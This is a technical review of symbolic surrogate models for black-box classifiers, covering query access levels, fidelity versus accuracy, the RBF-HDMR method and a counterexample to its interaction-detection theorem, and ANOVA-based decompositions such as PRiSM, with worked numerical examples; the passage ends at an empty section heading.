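# Symbolic surrogate models of black-box classifiers and their dependence on queries

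## Surrogates, queries and what a classifier returns

A surrogate model, or metamodel, is a simpler model that imitates another model. It is fitted to pairs of inputs and outputs collected from the original. Engineers use surrogates for simulations that take too long to run. In machine learning, the original is often a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes such as "approve" and "decline", and a surrogate is usually built because people can't interpret the classifier directly. A neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees computes its answer from thousands of parameters, none of which means much to a person on its own.

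A surrogate is symbolic when a person can read and manipulate it, like a formula or a short set of rules. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list decision trees, rules and linear models as the forms the field recognises as readable. Alaa and van der Schaar (2019), in *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, went further and searched for whole equations made of familiar functions. Which functions count as familiar depends on the audience. In their view, a physicist may accept Bessel functions, while a medical surrogate might have to keep to ordinary algebra. Length also affects readability. Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, repeat a warning that a linear model with a great many inputs is no easier to understand than a compact neural network.

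Most people who build symbolic surrogates have only query access to the classifier. They can submit any input and record the output, but they know nothing about the model's structure. The surrogate is therefore based on a finite set of input-output pairs, and its outputs for all other inputs are guesses about what the classifier would return.

### Why someone wants a formula for a finished model

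A formula lets readers answer questions about a model with simple algebra. Suppose a lender's classifier computes the score 4x1 − 2 and approves when the score is positive. A reader can see that only the first input matters, that each increase of 0.1 in x1 adds 0.4 to the score, and that the decision changes at x1 = 0.5. Abroshan, Mishra and Khalili (2023), in *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions*, describe the uses as estimating how much each input mattered in a single case, seeing the model's functional form, and finding which inputs interact. There is also an institutional reason to use formulas in medicine, where various clinical guidelines already call for an explicit equation behind a risk prediction, as Alaa and van der Schaar point out.

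A formula can also work without the original model. In *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms*, Pigot, Lisboa and colleagues (2026) turned models that predict death after heart transplantation into nomograms, charts on which a clinician adds up points to get a risk. They contrast this with popular explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME, which describe a model that remains in use and don't produce risk estimates themselves. One of their five source models was a published risk score, a kind of model that anyone can still query but nobody can retrain.

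Training a readable model on the original data is often better than explaining a black box. Marcinkevičs and Vogt distinguish models that are readable by design from explanations added to an existing model, and they note that for many datasets readability may not reduce accuracy. But a new model doesn't show how the existing one behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, stress that the same training data can yield models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so the data alone cannot determine how a particular model behaves. If a model is already used to make decisions about patients or loans, and someone wants to know what it does, the surrogate has to imitate that model.

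### Levels of access

What a surrogate's builder can learn depends first on what the model's operator reveals. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019), Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues distinguish five kinds of answer to a query: the top label alone, the top label with its confidence, the few most likely labels with their confidences, the confidence for every label, and the raw values from which the model computes the confidences. With two classes, the middle three give the same information, because the probability of "decline" is one minus the probability of "approve". An operator can also go further and reveal the model's internals.

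| Access | What comes back | Who chooses the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "approve" or "decline" | The person querying, unless the operator restricts queries to a fixed pool |
| Probability or score | A number between 0 and 1, or the log-odds behind it | The person querying, with the same possible restriction |
| Exact gradients | The slope of the score along each input at the chosen point | The person querying, if the operator supplies gradients as well as outputs |
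| Hidden activations | The values of the network's intermediate units for the chosen input | The person querying, or the operator if it hands over stored activations |
| Weights | Every parameter of the model | Nobody needs to, since one can read parameters without an input; the holder can also run the model on any input |

Anyone with the weights can compute everything in the rows above. Cen and Alur compare the two extremes of access to car safety testing, where queries let an auditor crash-test the car and the weights also let the auditor inspect every component. The table's entries for gradients and activations do not apply equally to every classifier. Only neural networks have hidden units, and the score of a decision-tree ensemble changes in steps, so its gradient is zero or undefined at every point.

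The inputs an auditor can query matter as much as the outputs the classifier returns. Cen and Alur define black-box access as queries of the auditor's own choice, so the auditor can test cases that have never arisen in practice. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) studies a narrower arrangement, in which the auditor of, say, a credit-approval system goes through a fixed pool of cases in random order. This auditor also makes queries, but cannot test kinds of cases that are missing from the pool.

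The literature usually classifies access by colour, but papers define the colours differently, so it is safer to state what the classifier returns. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses black for designing inputs and seeing outputs, grey for a limited view of the inner workings, such as activations or sampling probabilities, and white for full access, including weights and gradients. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) keeps that scheme and puts log-probabilities under grey. Pitsiorlas and colleagues use black for access to the decision alone and grey for access to a probability. They write that access to the value from which the model computes the probability is "sometimes referred to as white-box access", although it requires no parameters. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction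 models with a large language model through queries*, give their auditor that same value and call the audit black-box.

### Labels, probabilities and log-odds

A regression model returns the quantity it predicts, so one can compare a formula with it number for number. A classifier first computes a real number, its score s, and transforms it before returning an answer. The sigmoid function turns the score into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and a threshold turns the probability into a label. Inverting the sigmoid gives s = ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, so this kind of score is called the log-odds, or logit. Pitsiorlas and colleagues, however, use the word "score" only for the probability.

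Each step discards or hides information. The label shows only which side of the boundary an input falls on. The expressions 4x1 − 2, 40x1 − 20 and (x1 − 0.5)³ are positive for exactly the same inputs, so someone building a surrogate from labels alone cannot tell them apart. Well-placed queries can still trace the boundary.

A probability keeps more information than a label, but it flattens near 0 and 1. It climbs from 0.50 to 0.88 as the score rises from 0 to 2, and only from 0.9975 to 0.9997 as the score rises from 6 to 8. In exact arithmetic, the score can still be recovered from the probability. But a service that rounds to two decimals returns 1.00 for every score above about 5.3, which erases the differences among those cases. Even without rounding, a surrogate that minimises squared error on probabilities incurs almost no penalty for a two-unit error in the score when the probability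 is near 0 or 1.

The log-odds avoid this and also make the formula easier to read. A score that is a sum of separate effects remains a sum on the log-odds scale, but on the probability scale even the straight line 4x1 − 2 becomes an S-shaped curve, and the effect of one input depends on all the others. Pigot and colleagues decompose their models on the log-odds scale, and Liu and Yang evaluate their surrogates on it.

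Wetzel (2024), in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Classifiers with Symbolic Gradients*, describes a trained classifier as sigmoid(φ(g(x))), where g is a quantity that might have a simple formula and φ is an invertible distortion introduced by the network. Target values fix the scale in regression, but in classification many different φ put the same inputs on the same side of the boundary, so training need not produce a simple one. Converting the output to log-odds undoes the sigmoid but leaves φ(g(x)), the network's own decision function, in which a compact formula for g may still be hard to see. Wetzel still advises removing the sigmoid first, because gradients taken through it suffer from numerical artefacts.

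### Fidelity and accuracy

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate agrees with the model it imitates on a stated set of inputs, while accuracy is how closely it agrees with the true outcomes. Guidotti and colleagues measure both with the same statistics, but for fidelity they compare the surrogate's output with the black box's output instead of the truth. Jagielski and colleagues point out that the two goals conflict when a classifier makes mistakes, because a faithful copy should repeat the errors and an accurate model should not. For example, if a classifier labels 90 of 100 cases correctly, a perfect copy has 100% fidelity and 90% accuracy, while a surrogate that labels all 100 correctly has 90% fidelity and 100% accuracy.

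Measured fidelity also depends on the choice of statistic. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists label agreement, mean squared error and correlation among the common measures of a surrogate's fidelity. A surrogate can agree with every label and still have the wrong slope everywhere, as 40x1 − 20 does for the lender above.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows how far fidelity and accuracy can separate. The experiments use regression networks, which predict an amount, and not classifiers. For each network f, Eshbaugh fits a linear surrogate g to the network's outputs and computes a linearity score:

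λ = 1 − (mean squared difference between f and g) / (variance of f's outputs)

A λ of 1 means the surrogate reproduces the network exactly. A λ of 0 means it does no better than always predicting the network's average output, and a negative λ means it does worse. This is R² with the network's outputs in place of the true values. As a check, Eshbaugh trained a network on noisy values of x·sin(x) for x between −4 and 4. That curve is symmetric about zero, so no straight line can follow it, and λ was −0.01 even though the network fitted the target well.

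On a dataset of medical insurance costs, λ was 0.9186, so the linear surrogate reproduced about 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. Against the true costs, the network had an R² of 0.87 and the surrogate 0.67. An ordinary linear regression fitted to the true costs reached 0.78. The surrogate had the same form as that regression but did worse because it was fitted to the network's outputs.

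The drop is larger than the two mismatches suggest. The network leaves 13% of the variance in true costs unexplained, and the surrogate misses about 8% of the variance in the network's outputs. If these errors were unrelated, they would roughly add, and the surrogate would explain about 79% of the variance in true costs. The surrogate evidently tends to err in the same direction as the network, adding to its error. Eshbaugh reports one figure per model for this dataset and no spread over repeated trainings, so the exact gap may not be stable, though the definitions alone imply that a gap can exist.

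Fidelity also varies with the inputs used to measure it. On California house prices, Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income range and tested on the two ends. The linearity score was about 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, but 0.289 in the bottom tenth. In the top tenth, the surrogate predicted the true prices better than the network did, although its fidelity was the same as in the middle.

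That result conflicts with a principle from engineering, where "fidelity" has a different meaning. *Axioms for Model Fidelity Evaluation* (2025) defines fidelity as closeness to the real system, and one of its axioms holds that a surrogate always has lower fidelity than the model that generated its data. If the axiom is read as a claim about prediction error on every set of inputs, it fails on the expensive end of Eshbaugh's data.

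The right measure depends on what the surrogate is for. *When stakes are high* (2020) proposes surrogates that replace the black box in production, so it puts accuracy first and tests fidelity separately. In an audit, fidelity comes first, because a surrogate that corrects the model's mistakes would hide them from the auditor. *Learning outside the Black-Box* (2020) reports all three comparisons (model against truth, surrogate against model, surrogate against truth), so readers can pick the one they need. None of the three shows whether the surrogate relies on the same features as the model. Wetzel considers this the basic flaw of copying outputs, because two functions can agree on the data but compute their outputs differently.

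### The three-input example

A small invented classifier makes it possible to compare methods on one object whose every answer is known. It has three inputs, x1, x2 and x3, each between 0 and 1, and its score is

score = 4x1 − 2 − 4c

where c is 1 when x1, x2 and x3 are all above 0.9, and 0 otherwise. The score is in log-odds, and the label is "approve" when it is positive.

| x1, x2, x3 | Score | Probability | Label | 4x1 − 2 |
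|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 | −1.2 | 0.23 | decline | −1.2 |
| 0.70, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.69 | approve | 0.8 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.50 | 1.8 | 0.86 | approve | 1.8 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −2.2 | 0.10 | decline | 1.8 |

This classifier gives the same score as the lender's classifier above, 4x1 − 2, unless all three inputs exceed 0.9, so x2 and x3 make no difference over most of its range. When all three inputs do exceed 0.9, 4x1 − 2 alone would lie between 1.6 and 2, a clear approval, but the extra term lowers the score to between −2.4 and −2 and the label becomes "decline".

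## RBF-HDMR: a formula built along lines and planes

A surrogate for a slow simulation takes much longer to build when the simulation has many inputs. Trying five values of each input in every combination takes 25 queries for two inputs, but nearly 10 million for ten. *Metamodeling for High Dimensional Simulation-based Design Problems* (Shan and Wang, 2010) proposed RBF-HDMR to avoid this growth. The method queries a function mostly along lines and planes through a single point. It returns an explicit formula that shows which inputs matter, which have curved effects and which act together. *Turning Black-Box Functions Into White Functions* (Shan and Wang, 2011) extended the method to interactions among three or more inputs.

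Neither paper deals with classifiers. However, the method needs only query access, so one can run it on a classifier's score without changing anything.

### The expansion and its cut centre

HDMR stands for high-dimensional model representation. It writes a function of d inputs as a constant, plus a term for each input, a term for each pair, a term for each triple, and so on:

f(x) = f0 + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj) + … + f12…d(x1, x2, …, xd)

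Each term is a component function, and its order is the number of inputs it contains. Three inputs give eight terms (a constant, three one-input terms, three two-input terms and one three-input term), and d inputs give 2^d. The full expansion is always exact, because the last term, which contains all the inputs, is the difference between the original function and the sum of the other terms. The expansion saves work only if the high-order terms are small enough to drop.

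The equation alone doesn't determine the terms. One could move a constant from f0 into f1, for example, and the sum would stay the same. RBF-HDMR settles the matter by choosing a reference point x0, the cut centre, and defining the first terms as follows:

f0 = f(x0)

fi(xi) = f(xi, all other inputs at the centre) − f0

fij(xi, xj) = f(xi, xj, all other inputs at the centre) − fi(xi) − fj(xj) − f0

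A first-order term describes how the output changes along a line through the centre. A pair term describes the change on a plane through the centre that the two first-order terms don't account for. Higher-order terms follow the same pattern. Rahman (2013) notes in *Approximation Errors in Truncated Dimensional Decompositions* that every such term is zero when any of its inputs is at its centre value, and that "cut-HDMR", "anchored decomposition" and "anchored ANOVA" are names for the same construction.

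*Clustering based Multiple Anchors High-Dimensional Model Representation* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) relates the model's terms to the Taylor series for smooth functions. The term fi is the sum of all Taylor terms at the centre that involve only xi, and fij is the sum of those that involve both xi and xj but no other variables. A first-order model can therefore follow any curve along the lines through the centre parallel to the axes. But the accuracy of a model that omits higher-order terms depends on the distance from the centre.

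### From sampled values to formulas

The definitions above yield only tables of values, one for each line or plane. Shan and Wang turn each table into a formula with radial basis functions (the RBF in the name), which depend only on the distance to a sampled point. Their version, for a term with sampled points p1 to pn, is

f̂(x) = Σ βk · |x − pk|² · log|x − pk| + a linear function of x

The weights βk are chosen so that the formula passes exactly through every sampled value. If the values lie on a straight line, all the weights are zero and only the linear part remains. Shan and Wang prove that the assembled model also passes through every point used to build it, and their sampling procedure relies on this property.

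### The five sampling steps

1. Choose a cut centre at random and query it. The result is f0.
2. For each input, query one point close to each end of its range (within 1% of the range), with the other inputs at the centre. Fit the first-order term to these two values.
3. Check whether the fitted term also passes through the centre. If it does, treat the input's effect as linear and move on. If it doesn't, add the centre to the fit, query a random value along the line, and keep refitting and querying until the prediction error is within a tolerance.
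4. Pick one already sampled value for each input, combine them into a single new point and query it. If the first-order model predicts the result within the tolerance, stop.
5. Otherwise, take each pair of inputs in turn. Query one point that combines sampled values of the two inputs, with the rest at the centre. If the first-order model predicts it, drop the pair. If not, fit a pair term and add points until the error is within the tolerance.

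The papers give example tolerances for the relative error, 0.1 in 2010 and 0.01% in 2011.

The fourth step reuses sampled values because the first-order terms are exact at those values. If the model still gets the combined point wrong, the error must come from an interaction. However, a correct prediction shows only that the interactions are small, or cancel out, at that point.

The linearity test has a similar weakness, which matters for classifiers. Suppose the method queries the lender's approval probability instead of the score 4x1 − 2. The probability is 0.12 at x1 = 0, 0.50 at x1 = 0.5 and 0.88 at x1 = 1. These three points lie on a straight line, so with a centre at 0.5 the third step treats the effect as linear, and the surrogate misses the S-shape. At x1 = 0.25, the surrogate returns 0.31 where the lender's classifier returns 0.27.

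Working with log-odds removes that problem but creates another. Relative error divides by the output, and the log-odds are zero on the decision boundary, so tiny errors near the boundary become very large relative errors. Shan and Wang avoid percentage errors for this reason when they judge finished models, but they keep relative error in the sampling steps.

### A worked example

Shan and Wang illustrate the procedure with

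f = x1 + x2² + x1x3 − 4

where each input lies between 0 and 1 and the cut centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The output at the centre is −3. The other terms come out as follows.

| Term | Sampled values of the term | Exact form |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | −0.75 at 0; 0.75 at 1 | 1.5x1 − 0.75 |
| f2 | −0.25 at 0; −0.2139 at 0.19; 0 at 0.5; 0.4061 at 0.81; 0.75 at 1 | x2² − 0.25 |
| f3 | −0.25 at 0; 0.25 at 1 | 0.5x3 − 0.25 |
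| f13 | 0.25 at (0, 0) and (1, 1); −0.25 at (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (x1 − 0.5)(x3 − 0.5) |

The terms f12 and f23 are zero. Adding the exact forms to −3 gives back the original function.

The original formula has no term in x3 alone, yet f3 is not zero. The x3 line runs through the centre, where x1 is 0.5, so along that line the product x1x3 equals 0.5x3, and the method counts this as a first-order effect. The same product raises the slope of f1 from 1 to 1.5. The pair term contains only the remainder, (x1 − 0.5)(x3 − 0.5). If the centre were at x1 = 0, f3 would be zero. Shan and Wang therefore warn against matching component functions one by one with the terms of the underlying formula.

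The surrogate doesn't contain the exact forms in the table, apart from the linear ones. In place of x2² − 0.25 it has five weighted logarithmic terms plus x2 − 0.3977. This is a close approximation. At x2 = 0.35, which the method did not sample, it gives −0.126, and the true value is −0.1275. But a reader would be unlikely to recognise a square in it. A reader can see which inputs, curved effects and interactions an RBF-HDMR surrogate includes, but would have to plot the individual terms to understand their shape.

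In this example, whether the method detects the interaction also depends on the tolerance. The interaction changes the output by 0.25 at the ends of the x1 and x3 ranges, while the output lies between −4 and −1. With a relative tolerance of 0.1, the recombined point exposes the interaction in only 7 of the 20 combinations of two end values for x1, two for x3 and the five sampled values of x2. In the other 13, the method would stop with an additive formula. With the 2011 tolerance, the point exposes the interaction in all 20. The misses at 0.1 are largely due to the constant −4, which is unrelated to the interaction but makes the outputs larger in magnitude and the relative errors smaller.

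### Accuracy and cost in the published tests

In 2010, Shan and Wang tested the method on five mathematical functions, four with 10 inputs and one with 16. First-order models reached a mean R² of 0.97 on 10,000 new random points after about 70 evaluations each. They compared this with results Jin, Chen and Simpson published in 2001 for four other surrogates: ordinary radial basis functions, polynomials, regression splines and kriging (a form of interpolation that also estimates its own uncertainty). The best of the four had a mean R² of about 0.78.

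The gap overstates RBF-HDMR's advantage, because the 0.78 averages over small, medium and large samples, including some of about 34 points. With 250 points, the best rival scored slightly above 0.90, so RBF-HDMR was still ahead with far fewer evaluations, at least on these functions. However, a first-order model has no interactions, so a score of 0.97 means that the functions were close to sums of single-input effects and did little to test the method's search for interactions. Adding pair terms raised the average number of evaluations to 250 and left the mean R² at 0.97. On one function R² fell from 0.99 to 0.96, which Shan and Wang attribute to overfitting.

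RBF-HDMR was designed mainly to reduce the number of evaluations. On a test function scaled up to 300 inputs, it needed 47,979, whereas a full second-order expansion with five values per input would need 718,801. It saves evaluations by dropping pairs of inputs after a single query. There are 44,850 pairs among 300 inputs, so if each pair needs at least one test, more than nine tenths of the evaluations go to testing whether pairs interact. The user also can't tell in advance how many evaluations the method will need. *An adaptive RBF-HDMR modeling approach* criticises the original on this point and proposes a version that works within a fixed number of evaluations.

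For the harder 2011 tests, Shan and Wang chose 15 problems with at least 10 inputs, strong nonlinearity and several interacting inputs. They report accurate models for 14 of them, though "accurate" covers a wide range of R² values. On one problem with 30 inputs, R² was −2.64 at first order and only 0.77 at second order, after 5,368 evaluations. Adding higher-order terms did not always improve the fit. In a separate ten-input example, R² rose from 0.38 to 0.94 with pair terms, then fell to 0.92 with triples.

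### Three-way effects without pair effects

A method that handles triples has to decide which ones to test. With 300 inputs there are 4,455,100 triples, too many to query even once each. Shan and Wang (2011) narrow the choice with a claim they call Theorem 1, that a term in three or more inputs can exist only if all the lower-order terms among those inputs exist. For instance, if x1 and x2 have no pair term, the method can skip every triple that contains both.

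The three-input example breaks this rule. Its score is 4x1 − 2, lowered by 4 when all three inputs exceed 0.9. The cut centre is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), where the score is 0. Each cut line holds two inputs at 0.5 and each cut plane holds one, so the penalty never applies on any of them. The x1 line therefore gives 4x1 − 2, the other two lines are flat, and all three pair terms are zero. The three-way term f123 contains the whole penalty: it is −4 when all three inputs exceed 0.9 and 0 everywhere else.

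The method uses seven queries on the centre and the end points, and every linearity test passes. The eighth query is at the recombined point. If the method draws each input from its two end values, this point falls in the corner with probability 1/8, or 1/27 if the draw also includes the centre values. If the point is outside the corner, the prediction is right, and the method stops and returns 4x1 − 2.

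Suppose the point does land in the corner, at (1, 1, 1). The first-order model predicts a score of 2 and the classifier returns −2, so the method moves on to the pairs. It tests three more points, one per pair, and all three agree with the first-order model. Theorem 1 then rules out a three-way term, so the algorithm skips it. After 11 queries the surrogate is still 4x1 − 2, even though it predicts the wrong label for one of those queries.

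Theorem 2 in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. Under Theorem 2, a t-variable term exists if a model with all terms up to order t − 1 mispredicts a new point built from already sampled values. The mispredicted point at (1, 1, 1) is such a case with t = 3. Theorem 2 is correct if the lower-order terms are exact at that point. However, the algorithm checks Theorem 1 first and never reaches the test based on Theorem 2.

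The proof of Theorem 1 is wrong because a higher-order term can be nonzero even when all its lower-order terms are zero. Shan and Wang argue that a higher-order term requires its lower-order terms because its formula includes them, but the formula only subtracts them. When they are zero, the three-way term describes how the function behaves away from the lines and planes. Shan and Wang also argue that if a pair of inputs has no significant effect beyond the single-input effects, no larger group containing that pair can have one. The same assumption appears without proof in the 2010 paper's description of HDMR.

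The sharp edge of the corner is not to blame, as a smooth function shows:

f = (x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5)(x3 − 0.5)

With the centre at 0.5, the function is zero on every line and plane through it, so the three-way term is the entire function. A recombined point that uses end values always reveals an error here, but the algorithm still skips this term because of Theorem 1 and would return a surrogate that is zero everywhere.

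Ba, Melnyk and colleagues (2024) prove a correct version of the claim in *Sparse additive function decompositions facing basis transforms*. The mixed derivative of two inputs measures how the slope along one changes as the other changes. If it is zero everywhere in the domain, all terms that contain both inputs vanish. Shan and Wang's pair term covers only one plane. In the smooth example, the mixed derivative for x1 and x2 is x3 − 0.5, which is zero on the plane x3 = 0.5, where the pair test takes place, and nonzero everywhere else. To use the correct version, someone with query access would have to test pairs at other values of the remaining inputs, which takes more queries.

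Theorem 2 covers only failed predictions, but an algorithm also needs a rule for correct ones. Shan and Wang acknowledge that, strictly speaking, a correct prediction does not establish that higher-order terms are absent. They assume that exceptions are rare and adopt what they call a "loosened" condition, under which the method treats the t-variable and all higher-order terms as absent if the model exactly predicts the test point. In the three-input example, this kind of reasoning already ends the search in the 7 of 8 cases where the recombined point misses the corner. Shan and Wang attach no such caveat to Theorem 1.

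### Moving the centre

A different centre can reveal a hidden interaction. In the smooth example, moving the centre to (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) gives x1 and x2 a pair term of −0.1(x1 − 0.4)(x2 − 0.4), and the other two pairs get similar terms. Moving the centre is less likely to help in the three-input example, where the lines and planes still contain no penalty if all three of the centre's coordinates are 0.9 or less. A centre drawn at random from the cube meets this condition 73% of the time.

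Finding the corner from another centre can make the surrogate worse. With the centre at (0.5, 0.5, 0.95), the plane for x1 and x2 passes through the corner. If the test point happens to fall there, the method fits a pair term that subtracts 4 whenever x1 and x2 are both above 0.9, whatever the value of x3. The other two pair terms are still zero, so by Theorem 1 the method again leaves out the three-way term that would correct this. The mean squared error over the whole cube is 0.144, compared with 0.016 for the surrogate that missed the corner.

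Shan and Wang draw the centre at random but caution that a poor choice can cause large errors when the model omits important high-order terms. They cite the mathematician Ilya Sobol's suggestion to use a point whose output is close to the average. In the three-input example the average score is almost exactly 0, so such a point would have x1 near 0.5, while x2 and x3 could take any value.

Rahman quantifies the risk by comparing cut expansions with ANOVA expansions, which average over the other inputs instead of fixing them. If the centre is random, the expected squared error of a cut expansion that stops at order S is at least 2^(S+1) times that of the ANOVA expansion of the same order. For expansions that stop at pair terms, the factor is at least 8. In the three-input example it is exactly 8, with errors of 0.093 for the cut expansion and 0.012 for the ANOVA expansion. He therefore advises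 using cut expansions with caution, though they remain attractive because their queries take less computation.

Later methods use more than one centre. Xiong and colleagues group random inputs into clusters, build an expansion around the middle of each cluster and use the nearest expansion to predict each new case. In their experiments this was more accurate than averaging several expansions. However, the three-input example would need many clusters before this helped. If the clusters formed a regular grid of cubes, some centres would lie beyond 0.9 only with more than 125 cubes. Wu, Hajikolaei and Wang (2017), in *Employing partial metamodels for optimization with scarce samples*, move the centre at each round of a search for the best design and model only some of the inputs each time. They aim to find an optimum, which does not require a surrogate that is faithful everywhere.

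### The premise that high-order effects are rare

Shan and Wang base RBF-HDMR on the expectation that, in most well-defined physical systems, only interactions among a few inputs significantly affect the output. They take this from earlier work on HDMR and cite statistical analyses of many systems in which strong high-order effects rarely appeared. They also state that the method may be limited where high-order effects are significant.

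A related rule of thumb in statistics, called strong heredity, lets an interaction between two inputs into a model only if both inputs also have effects of their own. *An Easy-to-Implement Hierarchical Standardization for Variable Selection Under Strong Heredity Constraint* (2020) quotes figures from experiments in which a two-way interaction was significant in 33% of cases when both inputs had significant effects of their own, 4.5% when only one did and 0.48% when neither did. These figures support heredity as a guide to where to look first, but not as a theorem, and they don't cover three-way interactions among inputs that have no pairwise interactions. *Penalized Interaction Estimation for Ultrahigh Dimensional Quadratic Regression* (2019) points to a real dataset with interactions and no single effects, and repeats a warning from genetics that methods built on heredity may miss such cases.

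There is less reason to trust the premise for classifiers. A decision tree that checks three conditions in a row can give a special score to the cases that meet all three, and the corner in the three-input example is such a group. A training algorithm or a programmer puts that kind of rule there, so nothing in the physics of a system makes it unlikely.

Li, Liao and Chen (2025) still rely on the premise in *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy*, which estimates how likely a structure is to fail. They replace the radial basis functions with kriging and test each pair of inputs at a single point on its plane. They then search the whole input space for the most informative next point, but before querying it they reset all inputs outside the chosen term to their centre values. If the surrogate has no terms beyond pairs, every query used to improve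 it therefore lies on a line or plane through the centre, even when the search picked a point far from all of them. For more complex systems, they allow three-way terms and detect them with a similar procedure to the one for pairs.

### Problem 12 and the choice of error measure

RBF-HDMR failed on one of the 15 problems from 2011, problem 12, which Shan and Wang report in detail. The function is 100,000 times a product of 11 inputs, each between 0.1 and 100 and raised to a fixed power. Nine of the powers are close to zero. The other two, for x4 and x5, are about −4.67, so the output is tiny over most of the range but becomes very large when x4 and x5 both approach 0.1.

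After 146 evaluations, R² on the test points was 0.0000. The average error was 0.0114 standard deviations of the output, but the maximum error was 99.7. R² was 0.99 when Shan and Wang set the two extreme powers to 0, and 0.68 when they set them to −0.5. They attribute the failure to the steepness of the function. Theorem 1 doesn't seem to be the cause, since their structure matrices for this problem show that the method detected many interactions.

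A single extreme test point could explain all three figures. The errors are measured on 10,000 random test points. If one point accounts for practically all of the variation in the output, it lies about 100 standard deviations from the mean. A surrogate that misses that point and gets the other 9,999 right has a maximum error of 100, an average error of 0.01 and an R² of 0, almost exactly the reported results. Judged by average error alone, this surrogate looks excellent. On problem 13, the average error was slightly larger, at about 0.013, yet R² was 0.9997.

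The failure in problem 12 shows up in R² because the missed values are enormous. R² is much less sensitive to classifier behavior that is unusual but not extreme. In the three-input example, the surrogate 4x1 − 2 has an R² of 0.988 over the whole cube, higher than the mean of 0.97 in the 2010 tests. Its average error is 0.0035 standard deviations and its maximum is about 3.5. It mislabels every case in the corner but only one in a thousand overall.

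About ten of 10,000 random test points would fall in the corner, and they would show up in the maximum error. Shan and Wang note that a check of this size takes too long for the simulations they have in mind. With a classifier that answers queries quickly, it may take very little time.

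## ANOVA decompositions fitted to trained classifiers

*How to Open a Black Box Classifier for Tabular Data* (Walters, Ortega-Martorell and colleagues, 2023) applies the expansion behind RBF-HDMR to a trained classifier. It expands the classifier's log-odds into terms of one input, two inputs and so on, and keeps only the one- and two-input terms that help to predict the class. Statisticians call such an expansion a functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), because under suitable conditions its terms divide the variance of the output among the inputs and groups of inputs.

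Walters and colleagues named their method PRiSM, for "partial responses in structured models". It uses only the classifier's probabilities, so it works on neural networks, support vector machines and tree ensembles. The surrogate is a sum of curves and surfaces, and a reader can plot each one to see how much it adds to the log-odds in a given case.

### Anchoring and averaging

A term in x1 describes how the score changes with x1, but computing it requires values for the other inputs. PRiSM offers two ways to choose them, which Walters and colleagues call measures.

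To compute the term for an input x1, the method sets x1 to the value of interest. Under the Dirac measure, it holds the other inputs at their training medians, so the median point is the cut centre. Under the Lebesgue measure, it sets x1 to that value in every training case, leaves the other inputs as they are, and averages the resulting scores. It then subtracts a baseline, which is the score at the median point under the Dirac measure and the average score of the training cases under the Lebesgue measure. For a pair term, it sets two inputs at once and also subtracts their single-input terms.

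Suppose a classifier's score is 2x1 + 4x1x2, and its training data are five cases (x1, x2): (0.1, 0.8), (0.3, 0.2), (0.5, 0.1), (0.7, 0) and (0.9, 0.9). The median and average of x1 are both 0.5, while x2 has a median of 0.2 and an average of 0.4.

| Step | Dirac | Lebesgue |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Score at (0.5, 0.2): 1.4 | Average score of the five cases: 1.8 |
| Set x1 to 0.9 | Score at (0.9, 0.2): 2.52 | Average of 4.68, 2.52, 2.16, 1.80 and 5.04: 3.24 |
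| Term at x1 = 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.44 |
| Term at any x1 | 2.8x1 − 1.4 | 3.6x1 − 1.8 |
| Pair term | 4(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.2) | 4(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.4) |

The slope along x1 is 2 + 4x2. The Dirac term has the slope at the median of x2, and the Lebesgue term has the average slope. Both full expansions sum to the same score, but a reader who sees only the x1 curve needs to know which measure produced it.

Lebesgue curves take many more queries than Dirac curves because each point is an average that needs one query per training case, rather than a single query beyond the baseline. Unlike RBF-HDMR, PRiSM doesn't fit formulas to its curves. It computes the terms for a new case by querying the classifier again, so anyone who wants to use the surrogate without the classifier has to tabulate the curves first.

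The extra queries can reveal behaviour that the Dirac measure misses. Suppose the inputs in the three-input example are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. The Dirac terms add up to 4x1 − 2, which misses the corner, as RBF-HDMR did. To compute the Lebesgue pair term for x1 and x2 at 0.95, the method sets both inputs to 0.95 in every training case. About a tenth of those cases have x3 above 0.9, so the method queries the corner even if no training case lies there.

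The surrogate still gets the corner wrong. The Lebesgue terms up to pairs lower the score there by about 1.08, whereas the classifier lowers it by 4. The rest of the drop is in the three-way term, which PRiSM omits. The surrogate's score in the corner stays between 0.5 and 0.9, so it approves every case that the classifier declines there.

### Selecting a sparse set of terms

With d inputs, the decomposition has d(d + 1)/2 one- and two-input terms, or 300 for a credit dataset with 24 inputs. PRiSM uses the value of each term as an input to a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty, which sets the weights of uninformative terms to exactly zero. The remaining terms, multiplied by their weights, form the surrogate.

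This step affects fidelity because Walters and colleagues fit the regression to the true classes, not the black box's outputs, to maximise classification performance. On their real datasets the weights came out close to 1, which suggests that the regression left the surviving terms mostly unchanged. It can still drop a term that the classifier uses but that doesn't help predict the outcome, and an auditor might want to see that term.

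The surrogate also makes Shapley values easy to compute. Shapley values are a common way to divide a prediction among its inputs, and computing them normally requires a sum over all subsets of inputs. Walters and colleagues show that, under the Dirac measure, an input's Shapley value for the surrogate's log-odds is its own weighted term plus half of each weighted pair term that contains it.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

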